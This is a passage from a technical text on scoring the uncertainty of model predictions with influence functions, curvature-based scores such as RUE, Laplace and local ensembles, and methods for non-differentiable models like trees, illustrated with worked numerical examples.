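The score rises as the data become sparser, but too slowly, and it drops to zero when only one case is left. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (Nodet and George, 2026) divides each residual by one minus its leverage. This corrects the shrinkage of the residuals except where the leverage is 1, as in group C.

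### Why group D scores zero

The prediction for group D depends on a parameter that no training case affects. With damping, the Hessian entry for that parameter is λ, so the inverse exists. But every training gradient is zero in that position, so the similarity between the new case and every training case is zero, whatever the value of λ. The perturbed models all keep the parameter's initial value, so they agree and the score is zero, even though retraining from a different random start would give a different prediction.

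A large network can have the same problem in a less obvious form. If it has more parameters than there are training cases, the training gradients cannot cover every direction in parameter space. Part of a new case's gradient may lie along the uncovered directions, and that part adds nothing to the score if the Hessian doesn't mix these directions with the others.

*Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) warns that influence-based scores such as RUE "break down when underdetermination is present", which means that many different predictions fit the training data equally well. The paper argues that flat directions in the Hessian are a sign of extrapolation as well as a numerical problem, and it builds its own score from them. Group D supports the warning. Damping lets the calculation run without an error, but it produces the score that a perfectly reliable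 prediction would get.

### Networks that fit their training data almost perfectly

A network that has nearly memorised its training labels resembles group C throughout. With squared error, the residuals shrink towards zero while the curvature along the training gradients does not, so the scores shrink too. If all residuals shrank by the same factor, the ranking of predictions and the AUROC would not change. But a network may fit isolated cases exactly while leaving some error in dense, noisy regions, and predictions near the isolated cases then get better scores.

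With the usual classification loss, the negative log of the probability given to the correct class, the undamped score need not vanish as the model fits its training labels more closely. If a two-class model gives each training label a probability of 1 − ε, the residuals are ε and the curvature with respect to the log-odds is also about ε, so the squared residual cancels against the two inverse Hessians. Once damping has raised the smallest eigenvalue to one, the inverse Hessian can no longer grow as ε falls, and the score goes to zero here as well.

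RUE therefore meets the density criterion only under two conditions that the curvature argument leaves out. The similar training cases must have residuals that reflect the model's real errors, and the training gradients must cover the directions on which the new prediction depends. Both conditions can hold in practice. On a noisy sine curve, Gibson and colleagues tuned their related method to a network with ten hidden units, and its 90% bands contained the true curve 90% of the time within the training range and 86% of the time beyond it. They caution that uncertainty is not guaranteed to grow away from the data for other architectures or other shifts in the data. Schulam and Saria found that RUE usually detected large errors better than three other scores computed after training. However, their networks had a single hidden layer and a fixed weight penalty, so the results are little evidence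 of how RUE performs on networks that memorise their labels.

### What the derivation assumes

The loss and the penalty must be twice continuously differentiable in the parameters, since the linear step comes from differentiating the gradient. The parameters must also move only a little. Individual bootstrap weights can change from 1 to 0 or 3, so their combined effect must be small compared with the whole data set. Giordano and colleagues expect this combined change to shrink like 1/√n for well-behaved models, which would make the linear step's error shrink like 1/n, but they leave the proof for bootstrap weights to future work. Their error bounds also require the loss to curve upwards in every direction around the solution, which is usually not true of deep networks.

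All the perturbed models come from a single training run, which may not have reached a minimum. In effect, Schulam and Saria assume that each hypothetical refit would stop where its weighted gradient equals the original model's gradient at the end of training. A real refit could stop elsewhere or reach a different solution, and the score doesn't account for either possibility.

The training cases must also be independent draws from one population. Suppose someone accidentally enters every record in group B twice. The sum of squared residuals doubles to 160, the Hessian entry doubles to 8, and the score falls from 2.24 to √(160/64), or about 1.58. The copies contain no new information, but RUE counts them as four more patients. Repeated measurements of the same person have a similar effect, to the extent that their errors are correlated.

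## Choosing among curvature-based scores

RUE gives groups C and D its best possible score because it only reuses labels already in the training set. Other scores use the same gradients and Hessian but perturb something else, such as the parameters, and rank the four groups differently.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation turns the training loss into a probability distribution over parameters. Suppose the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the labels, and the weight penalty is the negative logarithm of a prior distribution. Then exp(−loss) is proportional to the posterior, the probability of each parameter vector given the data and the prior. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so a small parameter change δ raises the loss by about ½ δ · H̃δ, where H̃ is the Hessian including any penalty or damping. The exponential of minus this quadratic is a Gaussian centred on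 the trained parameters, with covariance H̃⁻¹. To first order, the variance of a prediction is therefore

score² = ∇f(x) · H̃⁻¹∇f(x).

The training set stays fixed here, and the parameters vary over the values that fit it about equally well. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) stress in *Laplace Redux* that inverting the Hessian is the only step beyond ordinary training, so the method also works on a network that someone else trained.

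Half the squared error is the negative log-likelihood of normally distributed labels with a variance of 1. In the four-group example, the standard deviation for a group of m cases is then 1/√m, which is 0.5 for A and B and 1 for C. In group D, only the damping adds curvature, so the standard deviation is 1/√λ, which is 10 for λ = 0.01 and 100 for λ = 0.0001.

Laplace therefore detects missing data, but it gives A and B the same score. In a linear model with squared error, the Hessian depends only on the inputs, so the labels don't enter the formula. Schulam and Saria conclude that the Laplace score reflects the density criterion but not local fit. Estimating the noise level instead of assuming it doesn't help, because a single estimate multiplies every group's variance by the same factor. The problem is smaller for classifiers, because a predicted probability p fixes the variance of a yes-or-no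 label at p(1 − p). Their Laplace scores miss noise only where the predicted probabilities are wrong.

The score for D is just the width of the prior, because damping by λ amounts to a normal prior with variance 1/λ. The choice of damping therefore matters more than it does for RUE. With the rule that Schulam and Saria use for both scores, λ is 1 in this example, and D's standard deviation falls to 1 while C's falls to 0.71. Daxberger and colleagues describe tuning the prior instead, either by performance on validation data or by choosing the variance that makes the training labels most probable. In the example, with a prior centred on zero, the second method gives a standard deviation of about 10, because the three groups with data all have means of 10. D's score would then also be about 10.

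McInerney and Kallus (2024), in *Hessian-Free Laplace in Bayesian Deep Learning*, obtain the same variance without a Hessian by refitting the model to minimise the training loss minus c times the prediction. The parameters move by about cH̃⁻¹∇f(x), and the prediction rises by c times the Laplace variance. With c = 1, the prediction rises from 10 to 10.25 for group A and from 10 to 11 for group C. For group D, only the penalty limits the rise. The Laplace variance therefore also measures how easily the prediction moves from its trained value when the loss slightly rewards a higher prediction.

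### Local ensembles

Madras and colleagues object to how the inverse Hessian weights flat directions. The undamped Laplace variance is the sum of (uⱼ · ∇f)²/cⱼ, where uⱼ are the eigenvectors of the Hessian and cⱼ their curvatures. Two directions with curvatures of 0.001 and 0.000001 are both flat for practical purposes, but the second gets a thousand times the weight, and numerical error can easily be larger than a curvature that small.

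Their own score, local ensembles, drops these weights. It removes the components of the prediction's gradient that lie along the m sharpest directions and takes the length of what is left:

score = ‖∇f(x) − Σ (uⱼ · ∇f(x)) uⱼ‖, with the sum over the m sharpest directions.

The score is proportional to the standard deviation of the prediction under a random perturbation that has equal variance in every remaining direction and none in the m sharp ones. Such a perturbation barely changes the training loss. Madras and colleagues rank directions by absolute curvature, so they also remove those in which the loss curves steeply downwards. Computing the score doesn't require damping or inverting the Hessian.

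The auditor has to choose m, and in the four-group example the result depends entirely on that choice:

| Sharp directions removed | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If m is too low, the score includes directions that the data do constrain, as happens to C in the first row. If m is too high, it leaves out directions that the data do not constrain, and D passes. Madras and colleagues recommend the smallest m for which the loss is nearly flat in every remaining direction. They add that there may be no suitable m if the data constrain every parameter, which is unusual for deep networks.

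As a practical rule, Dawid and colleagues take the smallest m at which the scores of all test cases begin to settle, which was 12 for their network of 720 parameters. The rule needs many flat directions. Removing one of seven hundred hardly shortens a gradient, whereas each step in the table above changes some group's score from 1 to 0. Trying many values of m takes little extra work, because an auditor who has the 100 sharpest directions can use them to compute the score for every smaller m. Memory often limits how large m can be, because each direction is a vector with one entry per parameter.

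Local ensembles can also indicate that a prediction depends on random choices in training. Without a penalty, for example, networks trained from different seeds would disagree about group D. On four tabular data sets, Madras and colleagues found correlations of 0.50 to 0.87 between the score and the disagreement among twenty networks that differed only in their seed. But the score can be high even when the networks agree. With a small weight penalty, every training run would bring D's parameter to zero, and the networks would agree on a prediction that no data support. The score for D would still be 1, provided the auditor counted the slight curvature from the penalty as flat. Like RUE, the score describes only the region around one solution.

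A score of 1 can be read as a standard deviation, in the units of the prediction, only after someone chooses the size of the parameter perturbation. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, sets this size with a Gaussian distribution over parameters that has variance 1 in every direction that leaves the training predictions unchanged and variance 0 in all others. For a linear model with a standard normal prior and noiseless labels, this distribution is the exact posterior. Miani calls the thesis's Bayesian assumptions "arguably extreme", and the method, like local ensembles, ignores label noise.

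### Ho and HeC3

Nodet and George derive two scores from linear regression, where every prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. Setting the gradient of the penalised squared error to zero gives the parameters H̃⁻¹ Σ yᵢxᵢ, and hence

f(x) = Σ sᵢyᵢ, with sᵢ = x · H̃⁻¹xᵢ.

For a network, the gradient of the prediction at each input replaces the input itself, so that sᵢ = ∇f(x) · H̃⁻¹∇f(xᵢ). RUE squares this similarity. The replacement assumes that training reached a minimum and that a refit on different data would move the parameters only slightly.

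Ho, short for homoscedastic, keeps the training inputs fixed and imagines new labels with the same noise variance σ² everywhere. If the noise is independent from case to case, the variance of the weighted sum is σ² Σ sᵢ². Nodet and George estimate σ² by the mean squared residual:

Ho² = σ̂² Σ sᵢ², with σ̂² = (1/n) Σ rᵢ².

HeC3 imagines the loss of whole training cases. It removes each case in turn, squares the change in the prediction and adds up the squares, which is a jackknife estimate of the variance. In linear regression each change is exactly sᵢrᵢ/(1 − hᵢ) in size, which is the influence estimate with the leverage correction (hᵢ is the leverage). The score is therefore

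HeC3² = Σ sᵢ² [rᵢ/(1 − hᵢ)]².

The term in square brackets is the jackknife residual. The name HeC3 comes from HC3, an estimator that James MacKinnon and Halbert White published in 1985 for data whose noise level varies from case to case.

The large-sample formula for RUE, the plain sandwich, is the same sum with rᵢ² in place of the squared jackknife residual. All three scores multiply sᵢ² by an estimate of the noise in label i. Ho uses the same average for every case, so group B's scattered labels raise group A's score as much as they raise group B's.

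Adding a small penalty shows what the leverage correction does for group C. Suppose the training loss includes an extra ½ × 0.1 × θ² for each parameter θ. The prediction for C then minimises ½(θ − 10)² + 0.05θ², which gives 10/1.1, or about 9.09, and leaves a residual of about 0.91 in size. The Hessian entry is 1.1, so the similarity between a new case and the training case is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and the leverage is the same.

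- The plain sandwich gives 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83.
- HeC3 divides this by 1 − 0.91 (more precisely, 0.0909), which gives about 9.1.

Removing the case leaves only the penalty, so the prediction falls from 9.09 to 0. HeC3 matches this change exactly, and the plain sandwich is too small by a factor of 11.

But the 9.1 is the distance from the prediction to zero, the penalty's default value, and may not be close to how much the prediction varies between samples. If the label in group C were 1, HeC3 would be 0.91, and if it were 0, HeC3 would be 0, although a single case supports the prediction either way. Adding a constant to all the labels would therefore change C's score. In groups with more cases, HeC3 is steadier but somewhat too high on average. Without a penalty and with a noise variance of 1, its expected square for a group of m cases is 1/(m − 1), while the true variance is 1/m.

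Neither score helps with group D, where every sᵢ is zero, as it is for RUE.

The Laplace score avoids this because its formula has an extra term. In a linear model with unit noise,

∇f(x) · H̃⁻¹∇f(x) = Σ sᵢ² + λ‖H̃⁻¹∇f(x)‖².

The sum on the right is Ho² with σ̂² = 1, and the last term is the prior's contribution. For D the sum is zero and the last term is 1/λ. The following table gives each score with the penalty of 0.1:

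| Score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, unit noise | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 3.16 |
| Ho | 1.48 | 1.48 | 2.77 | 0 |
| Plain sandwich | 0.36 | 2.18 | 0.83 | 0 |
| HeC3 | 0.48 | 2.89 | 9.09 | 0 |
| Local ensembles, m = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Nodet and George recommend comparing Ho with HeC3 to find out why a prediction is uncertain. If HeC3 is high and Ho is low, they suspect noisy labels and advise cleaning them. If both are high, they suspect scarce data and advise collecting more. In their tests, the ratio of HeC3 to Ho identified deliberately mislabelled groups of images well, but it can mislead. Group C's ratio is 3.3, higher than B's 1.9, although C's problem is that it has only one case. An auditor who sees a high ratio should therefore check the leverage of the most similar training cases before attributing the uncertainty to noisy labels.

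### Other covariances and cheaper curvature

Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, treat the choice of score as a choice of covariance for a Gaussian over parameters. The candidates are H⁻¹ (Laplace), J⁻¹ and the sandwich H⁻¹JH⁻¹, where J is the sum of the outer products of the training gradients. They derive the sandwich with the infinitesimal jackknife, fitting a Gaussian to the estimated parameters of all n leave-one-out refits. The fitted covariance is the sandwich divided by n, because leaving out one case changes a model much less than a bootstrap resample does. The factor of n does not matter in practice, because they multiply the chosen covariance by a constant tuned on held-out data.

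J⁻¹ needs only first derivatives, but it can reverse the effect of noise. In the unpenalised example, the entries of J are the sums of squared residuals, 2 for A and 80 for B. The standard deviations are 0.71 for A and 0.11 for B, so B, the group with the scattered labels, looks about six times as certain as A. The formula relies on the assumed noise level being right, in which case large gradients mean that the data are informative.

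Lu and colleagues also use the variance to make a classifier's probabilities less extreme, rather than reporting it separately, with a formula that avoids sampling. For two classes, they divide the log-odds by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² is the variance of the log-odds. A prediction with log-odds of 2 has a probability of 0.88, and a variance of 4 lowers this to 0.78. The inverse Hessian worked best of the three covariances when they tested whether a digit classifier could recognise images of letters as unfamiliar. That test measures how well each covariance detects missing data, which is where the sandwich is weakest, so it is poor evidence about how they handle noisy labels.

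The sketched-curvature score of Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, keeps Laplace's perturbation but measures the expected change in the whole predicted distribution. A classifier therefore gets a single score for all its classes. For a model with one output and unit noise, the score is the Laplace variance. Sharma and colleagues replace the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which has no negative curvatures, and estimate its k sharpest directions from a small random summary of the matrix. With damping λ, the score becomes

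score² ≈ (1/λ) [‖∇f(x)‖² − Σ (cⱼ/(cⱼ + λ)) (uⱼ · ∇f(x))²], with the sum over those k directions.

The formula treats every direction outside the k it keeps as completely flat, so it can overestimate the uncertainty but not underestimate it, apart from errors in the estimated directions. With k = 2 and λ = 0.01, group C gets a standard deviation of 10, the same as D, instead of about 1. If λ is much smaller than the k curvatures, the result is nearly the squared local-ensembles score divided by λ. As with local ensembles, the auditor must choose how many directions to keep, but here a poor choice can only make the uncertainty estimate too high. Like Laplace, the score does not use the training labels directly, so it gives A and B the same value.

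### Matching the score to the suspicion

RUE, Laplace, Ho and HeC3 all use the vector H̃⁻¹∇f(x), so after computing it for one score, an auditor can get the others with little more than inner products with the training gradients. Reporting the scores separately is more useful than combining them, because B needs cleaner labels or better features, whereas C and D need more data.

| The auditor suspects | Score that can detect it | What can mislead the auditor |
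|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels on similar cases | RUE, or HeC3 where similar cases are few | RUE's residuals shrink if the network memorises its labels; HeC3 can mistake an isolated case for a noisy one |
| Thin data | Laplace or Ho; HeC3 for a prediction that rests on one case | Laplace and Ho assume one noise level in regression, and HeC3 depends on where the penalty pulls the prediction |
| No data | Laplace with small damping, local ensembles, or the score of Sharma and colleagues | Heavy damping hides the problem from Laplace, and removing too many directions hides it from local ensembles |
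| Dependence on random choices in training | Local ensembles | The score misses distant solutions, which only retraining from other seeds can reveal |

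## Why the audit needs a differentiable model

Influence functions and curvature-based scores use derivatives with respect to the model's parameters. For some models these derivatives don't exist, and for others they are only weakly related to how the model would change if its training data changed.

### Three kinds of derivative

| Derivative | What it measures | What uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient of each training case, gᵢ | How strongly the case pulls on the parameters | Influence functions, RUE, HeC3 |
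| Second derivatives of the training loss, H | How firmly the data hold the parameters in place | Influence functions and all the scores |
| Gradient of the new prediction, ∇f(x) | How far the prediction moves when the parameters move | Influence functions and the closed-form scores |

RUE doesn't need ∇f(x), because its algorithm reruns the model with each set of perturbed parameters and records the new predictions. This helps when the final output is discrete. Suppose hospital software turns a risk estimate into "admit" or "discharge". The derivative of that output is zero everywhere except at the threshold, so a closed-form score would be zero for nearly every patient. With RUE, the auditor can count how many perturbed models reverse the decision. But the model must still be differentiable at the training inputs, since each gᵢ contains the gradient of a training prediction.

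The audit needs derivatives with respect to the parameters, not the inputs. The four-group model takes the name of a group as its input, which can't be changed by a small amount, but the audit works because the predictions vary smoothly with the four parameters. A model that predicts a distance-weighted average of the training labels can be smooth in its input yet have no trained parameters, and therefore no Hessian.

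### A tree with one split

A decision tree sorts cases by yes-or-no tests on their inputs and predicts the average training label in each resulting group, or leaf. A stump is a tree with a single test. Suppose a stump minimises the squared error on the points (1, 0), (2, 5) and (3, 10), where the first number is the input and the second is the label. If the third point has weight w, the two possible splits compare as follows:

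| Split | Prediction at x = 2 | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 2 | (5 + 10w)/(1 + w) | 25w/(1 + w) |
| Between 2 and 3 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

The two errors are equal at w = 1. Just below 1, the first split is better and the prediction is close to 7.5, while just above 1, the second is better and the prediction is 2.5. The influence function is the derivative of the prediction with respect to w at w = 1, which doesn't exist because the prediction jumps there.

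The failure also occurs without a tie. If the third label is 11 instead of 10, the errors at w = 1 are 18 and 12.5, so the stump splits between 2 and 3. A small change in the weight then doesn't affect the prediction at x = 2, so the derivative exists and equals zero. But the split moves once the weight falls below about 0.53, and without the third point the prediction is 5. The influence function would estimate the effect of removing that point as zero, but the actual effect is 2.5.

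Real trees behave like this too. When the true relationship is a smooth curve, the error in an estimated split point shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, according to *Confidence sets for split points in decision trees* (2007). Halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary parameter. In *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022), Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd found that, in models that add up many small trees, removing one or a few training cases often changed the trees' structure. Influence methods made for trees avoid the problem by holding the splits fixed.

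*Towards a Unified Framework for Uncertainty-aware Nonlinear Variable Selection with Theoretical Guarantees* (2022) replaces the hard tests in a random forest's trees with smooth curves, and notes that a steeper curve matches the forest better but may make the predictions less smooth. Doing the same to the stump, with a curve that rises smoothly from one leaf's value to the other's, doesn't help much. Retraining with a smooth curve gives a different model, which centres the curve on x = 2, fits all three points exactly and predicts 5 whatever the third point's weight. If the auditor keeps the old split and only smooths it slightly, the derivative describes only small movements around that split, not the jump to the other one.

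### Which models qualify

| Model | Does it qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, logistic and other generalised linear models | Yes, with a smooth penalty | The loss is smooth in the coefficients |
| Networks with smooth units (tanh, softplus, GELU) | Yes | Every step is smooth in the weights |
| ReLU networks | Usually | The kinks lie inside the network, and training rarely stops exactly on one |
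| Support vector machines with hinge loss | After smoothing | Training leaves some cases exactly on the kink |
| Pipelines with discrete steps | In part | The audit covers only the differentiable part |
| Trees, forests, boosted trees, rule lists | No | Splits and rules change in jumps |
| Nearest neighbours | No | There are no trained weights, and removing a neighbour brings in another |

### Kinks in the loss

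A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier trained to keep every training case at least a fixed margin from the boundary between the classes. Its hinge loss is max(0, 1 − s), where s is the case's score multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. The loss falls in a straight line until s = 1 and is zero from there on, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at s = 1, where it is undefined.

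Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a linear SVM that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. They first set the derivatives at the kink in the hinge loss to zero. For a misclassified test image, this made the estimated effects of removing training images far too large. With this choice, the hinge loss has no curvature, so the Hessian contains only the weight penalty, and the estimates don't account for how the other training images limit changes in the weights.

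They then kept the trained weights but replaced the loss in the influence calculation with a smooth version,

t log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t)),

which approaches the hinge as t goes to zero. They compared the estimates with the results of retraining on the original hinge loss, for the 100 most influential training images. The correlation was 0.95 with t = 0.001 and 0.91 with t = 0.1. They reported a similar pattern for other test images.

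Training an SVM typically leaves some cases exactly at s = 1, where they limit how far the weights can move. The smoothing works because it restores this limit in the approximation, since the smoothed loss has a second derivative of 1/(4t) at s = 1, or 250 for t = 0.001. *Approximate Leave-One-Out for High-Dimensional Non-Differentiable Learning Problems* (2018) derives the leave-one-out formula for a smoothed loss and then lets the smoothing go to zero, which removes the need to choose t.

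A penalty can also have kinks. The lasso penalises the absolute value of each coefficient, which has a kink at zero, and training sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The usual remedy is to drop those coefficients and apply the formula to the rest, which assumes that removing a case would leave the same coefficients at zero. *Approximate Leave-one-out Cross Validation for Regression with ℓ₁ Regularizers* (2023) found that this assumption was usually false in simulations with the elastic net, a related penalty. Most leave-one-out fits had a different set of non-zero coefficients from the full fit, although the number of changes grew more slowly than the number of coefficients.

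### Kinks inside a network

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Its second derivative is undefined at zero and zero everywhere else, which *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) calls "missing curvature". The Hessian of a ReLU network can still be nonzero, because a curved loss such as the squared error supplies curvature. As long as no unit switches on or off, the output is linear in the weights of any one layer. *Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) shows that, for a network with one hidden layer, each layer's block of the Hessian can then be computed exactly from the loss and the first derivatives of the predictions.

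Training rarely stops exactly on a kink. With a finite number of training cases, the Hessian at a given point exists with probability 1, as *Nonlinear Inductive Matrix Completion based on One-layer Neural Networks* (2018) notes. In an example from *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026), however, a weight penalty shrinks a unit's weights to zero, which puts the unit on its kink for every input. An auditor can check for this by computing each unit's input on every training case and looking for zeros.

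Passing that check doesn't make the approximation accurate, because units may switch on or off between the original parameters and the perturbed ones. For example, suppose a unit's inputs on 100 training cases are evenly spaced from −0.99 to 0.99. Half the cases switch it on, so the slope of its summed output with respect to its bias (a constant added to the input) is 50. Raising the bias by 0.1 switches the unit on for five more cases, which increases the slope to 55. The slope has changed at an average rate of 50 per unit of bias, even though the second derivative at the starting point is zero. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) analyses this curvature that the second derivative misses, and finds that its effect on the loss can be positive, negative or zero.

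Softplus, t log(1 + exp(z/t)) for an input z, smooths a ReLU the way Koh and Liang smoothed the hinge. In the example, softplus with t = 0.1 gives a second derivative of almost exactly 50. With t = 0.001 it gives only 0.09, because no case lies close enough to the kink. The narrow smoothing that worked best for the SVM can therefore fail for a ReLU network, where training doesn't place cases on the kinks. With more training cases, a smaller t would work.

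*Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) temporarily replaces the ReLUs in trained networks with smooth activations, leaving the weights unchanged. It does this because it needs second derivatives with respect to the inputs, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. The replacement may shift the predictions slightly during the analysis. The trained weights may also no longer be at a minimum of the smoothed loss, so in an influence-based audit the auditor should subtract the average gradient before computing RUE.

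There is little direct evidence on how well this works for influence estimates. Koh and Liang suggested that their result would carry over to ReLUs, but they obtained it on a linear model, and their convolutional network used tanh units. Schulam and Saria tested RUE on softplus networks. These experiments don't show how much ReLU kinks distort the estimates.

### Differentiable but not smooth enough

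Nearly every training algorithm for neural networks is a long series of differentiable steps, so in principle one can differentiate the final prediction with respect to a training case's weight by working back through the whole run. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, developed an efficient way to do this, but found that for standard training routines the derivatives were often infinite and generally unhelpful. Small changes in the training setup can change a derivative too quickly for it to be a useful guide.

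They propose a measure of this problem that needs only three training runs. In an audit, the developer would train with a case's weight at 1, 1 + h and 1 + 2h, keeping the random seed fixed, and compare the two slopes:

|f(1 + 2h) − 2f(1 + h) + f(1)| / h²,

where f is the prediction of interest. For the label 16 in group B of the four-group example, h = 0.1 gives about 0.7. For the third point of the original stump it gives 500, if the stump resolves the tie in favour of the first split, and 50,000 with h = 0.01. A value that keeps growing as h shrinks is a sign that the derivative doesn't exist. The check is practical only for models that are cheap to retrain.

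### Pipelines with discrete steps

Many deployed models combine a differentiable part with non-differentiable steps. Those steps matter to the audit if they would change with the training data.

A fixed step before the trained part of the model doesn't have to be differentiable. A rule that sorts ages into ten-year bands stays the same whatever the training sample, so the audit can treat the bands as the inputs. Frozen layers can be treated the same way. In one experiment, Koh and Liang trained only the top layer of an existing image network, which amounts to logistic regression on the features from the layers below. Kinks in the frozen layers then don't matter, but the audit also leaves out any uncertainty about those layers.

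Steps that depend on the training data are a bigger problem. In *Benchmarking Methods for Pointwise Reliability*, Correia, Paredes and colleagues (2025) trained a logistic regression to predict whether patients at an Indonesian hospital needed inpatient care, after dropping two blood measurements that correlated strongly with others. An influence-based audit of this model would treat that selection as fixed, although another sample of patients might have led to a different one. The resulting score would leave out the uncertainty about which measurements to drop.

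A model's last step can also be discrete. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) replaces the output layer of a language model with simpler classifiers, such as nearest neighbours, that work on the model's internal features. Influence functions could trace how training data shaped the features but do not apply to the nearest-neighbour step.

### Access to weights and data

An auditor may be unable to use influence functions even when a model is fully differentiable. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) describes them as "requiring access only to the gradients and Hessian of the model", but someone who uses a model through a web interface has neither. Sending slightly altered inputs lets the user estimate derivatives with respect to the inputs, but influence functions need derivatives with respect to the model's parameters. Conversely, a hospital may have a random forest, its code and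 every training record, and still be unable to use influence functions because the derivatives don't exist. It can instead retrain the forest without selected cases, or use a score that needs no gradients.

Lack of access is easier to fix, because the developer can run the audit or publish what it requires. The model of Correia and colleagues has eight inputs and an intercept, so it has nine coefficients. Its sandwich variance is a symmetric nine-by-nine matrix with 45 distinct entries. If the developers published those 45 numbers along with the coefficients, anyone could compute the large-sample RUE score for a new patient without seeing any of the 3,970 training records.

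To trace a prediction to individual patients, the auditor needs each patient's gradient. In logistic regression, that gradient is the residual times the patient's inputs, and its intercept entry is the residual. Dividing the gradient by the residual recovers the patient's full record, unless the residual is zero. Stored gradients can therefore be as confidential as the data.

### Is RUE model-agnostic?

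Researchers disagree about whether to call RUE "model-agnostic". Dawid and colleagues describe their Hessian-based toolbox, which includes RUE, as "agnostic of the model architecture". Correia and colleagues call RUE "a model-agnostic approach" in their review of earlier work. But Nicora and colleagues list it among methods that depend on the classifier's properties, because it works only "provided that the gradient of its loss function is accessible".

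Dawid and colleagues are right that RUE, unlike Bayesian training or Monte Carlo dropout, doesn't require a particular network design or training procedure. But they go too far in saying that the toolbox applies to any model whose learning scheme relies on training and test losses. The stump also minimises a training loss, but it isn't differentiable. They tested the toolbox only on small convolutional networks, so their results don't test the broader claim.

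Correia and colleagues describe RUE as "model-agnostic", which holds for their own logistic regression, where RUE would have worked. But they also use the term for methods that compare a new case with similar training cases and would work equally well for a forest, and RUE is not model-agnostic in that sense.

Nicora and colleagues are right about which models qualify for RUE, and the random forest in their experiments does not. Their condition that the gradient be "accessible" is incomplete, because RUE also needs second derivatives. It is also ambiguous, since "accessible" could mean either that the gradient exists or that the auditor can obtain it. It would be clearer to call RUE architecture-agnostic and keep "model-agnostic" for methods that need no derivatives of the model.

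## Scoring predictions when there are no gradients

An auditor checking a random forest or a set of boosted trees still wants to know which training cases a prediction depends on and how much it would vary with a different training sample. Some methods use derivatives that do exist for trees. Others retrain the model or assess a prediction using the training cases closest to its input.

### Boosted trees with the splits held fixed

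Boosted trees make a prediction by adding up the outputs of many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before it. A tree's splits change in jumps when the data change, but if the splits are fixed, the leaf values change smoothly. Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues (2018) therefore hold the splits fixed in *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees*. Their LeafRefit method removes a training case and recomputes every leaf value, while LeafInfluence takes the derivative of the leaf values with respect to the case's weight.

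For half the squared error, and leaving out the learning rate (a factor that shrinks each tree's contribution), the derivative of a leaf's value θ is

dθ/dwᵢ = −(gᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼ)/m.

Here m is the number of training cases in the leaf, and gᵢ is the prediction for case i after this tree is added, minus the case's label, or zero if case i is in another leaf. Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which the earlier trees' prediction for case j changes with case i's weight, and the sum runs over the cases in the leaf. Without the sum, this is the ordinary influence formula for a model with one parameter. The sum is needed because reweighting a case changes the predictions for every case in its leaf, which changes the errors the next tree fits, and so on through all the trees.

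Keeping track of this cascade takes a lot of computation. Brophy and colleagues found that LeafInfluence took longer to set up than retraining the model once per training case. Their own method, BoostIn, ignores the cascade and adds up a contribution from every tree in which the training case and the new case share a leaf:

influence = Σ e · η gᵢ/(m + λ), with the sum over those trees.

In this formula, e is the prediction for the new case at that stage minus its label, η is the learning rate and λ is the penalty on leaf values. A positive result means the training case lowers the loss on the new case. If the label is unknown, an auditor can leave out e and estimate the change in the prediction itself. BoostIn was more than 10,000 times faster than LeafInfluence.

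The stump from the previous section shows what freezing the splits misses. It was trained on the points (1, 0), (2, 5) and (3, 11), splits between 2 and 3, and predicts 2.5 at x = 2. Removing a point changes that prediction as follows:

| Removed point | LeafInfluence | LeafRefit | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1.25 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| (3, 11) | 0 | 0 | +2.5 |

In the first row, LeafInfluence's estimate is too small because, as in group B, it still counts the removed case in the curvature. In the second row, both methods miss the effect entirely because removing the case moves the split.

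Sharchilev and colleagues measured this failure on census income data. They compared LeafRefit's ranking of training cases with the ranking from actual retraining, scoring perfect agreement as 1. Agreement was 1.00 for cases whose removal left the splits unchanged and 0.10 for cases whose removal changed them. LeafInfluence scored 1.00 on both groups, but they compared it with the derivative it is designed to compute, not with retraining, so this result doesn't show that it can predict the effect of removing a case.

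A comparison by Brophy and colleagues suggests that an auditor can identify influential groups of training cases better with some influence estimates than with leave-one-out retraining. They used 22 data sets and four popular implementations of boosted trees. For each of 100 test cases, they ranked the training cases by influence, removed the top 0.1% to 2%, retrained and measured how much the loss on the test case rose. LeafRefit did best, followed by BoostIn and LeafInfluence at about the same level. The ranking from leave-one-out retraining did only slightly better than a random one.

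Leave-one-out retraining found the most influential case. But removing the two cases it ranked highest had less effect, on average, than removing only the top one, because the changes in tree structure from removing each case separately don't sum to the change from removing both. An auditor should therefore retrain without a record to measure its effect on a prediction, but it is better to hold the splits fixed when looking for the set of cases that supports the prediction.

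An auditor could also sum the squared frozen-split influences, as RUE does with ordinary influences. The score would include uncertainty about the leaf values but not about the splits.

### The infinitesimal jackknife for random forests

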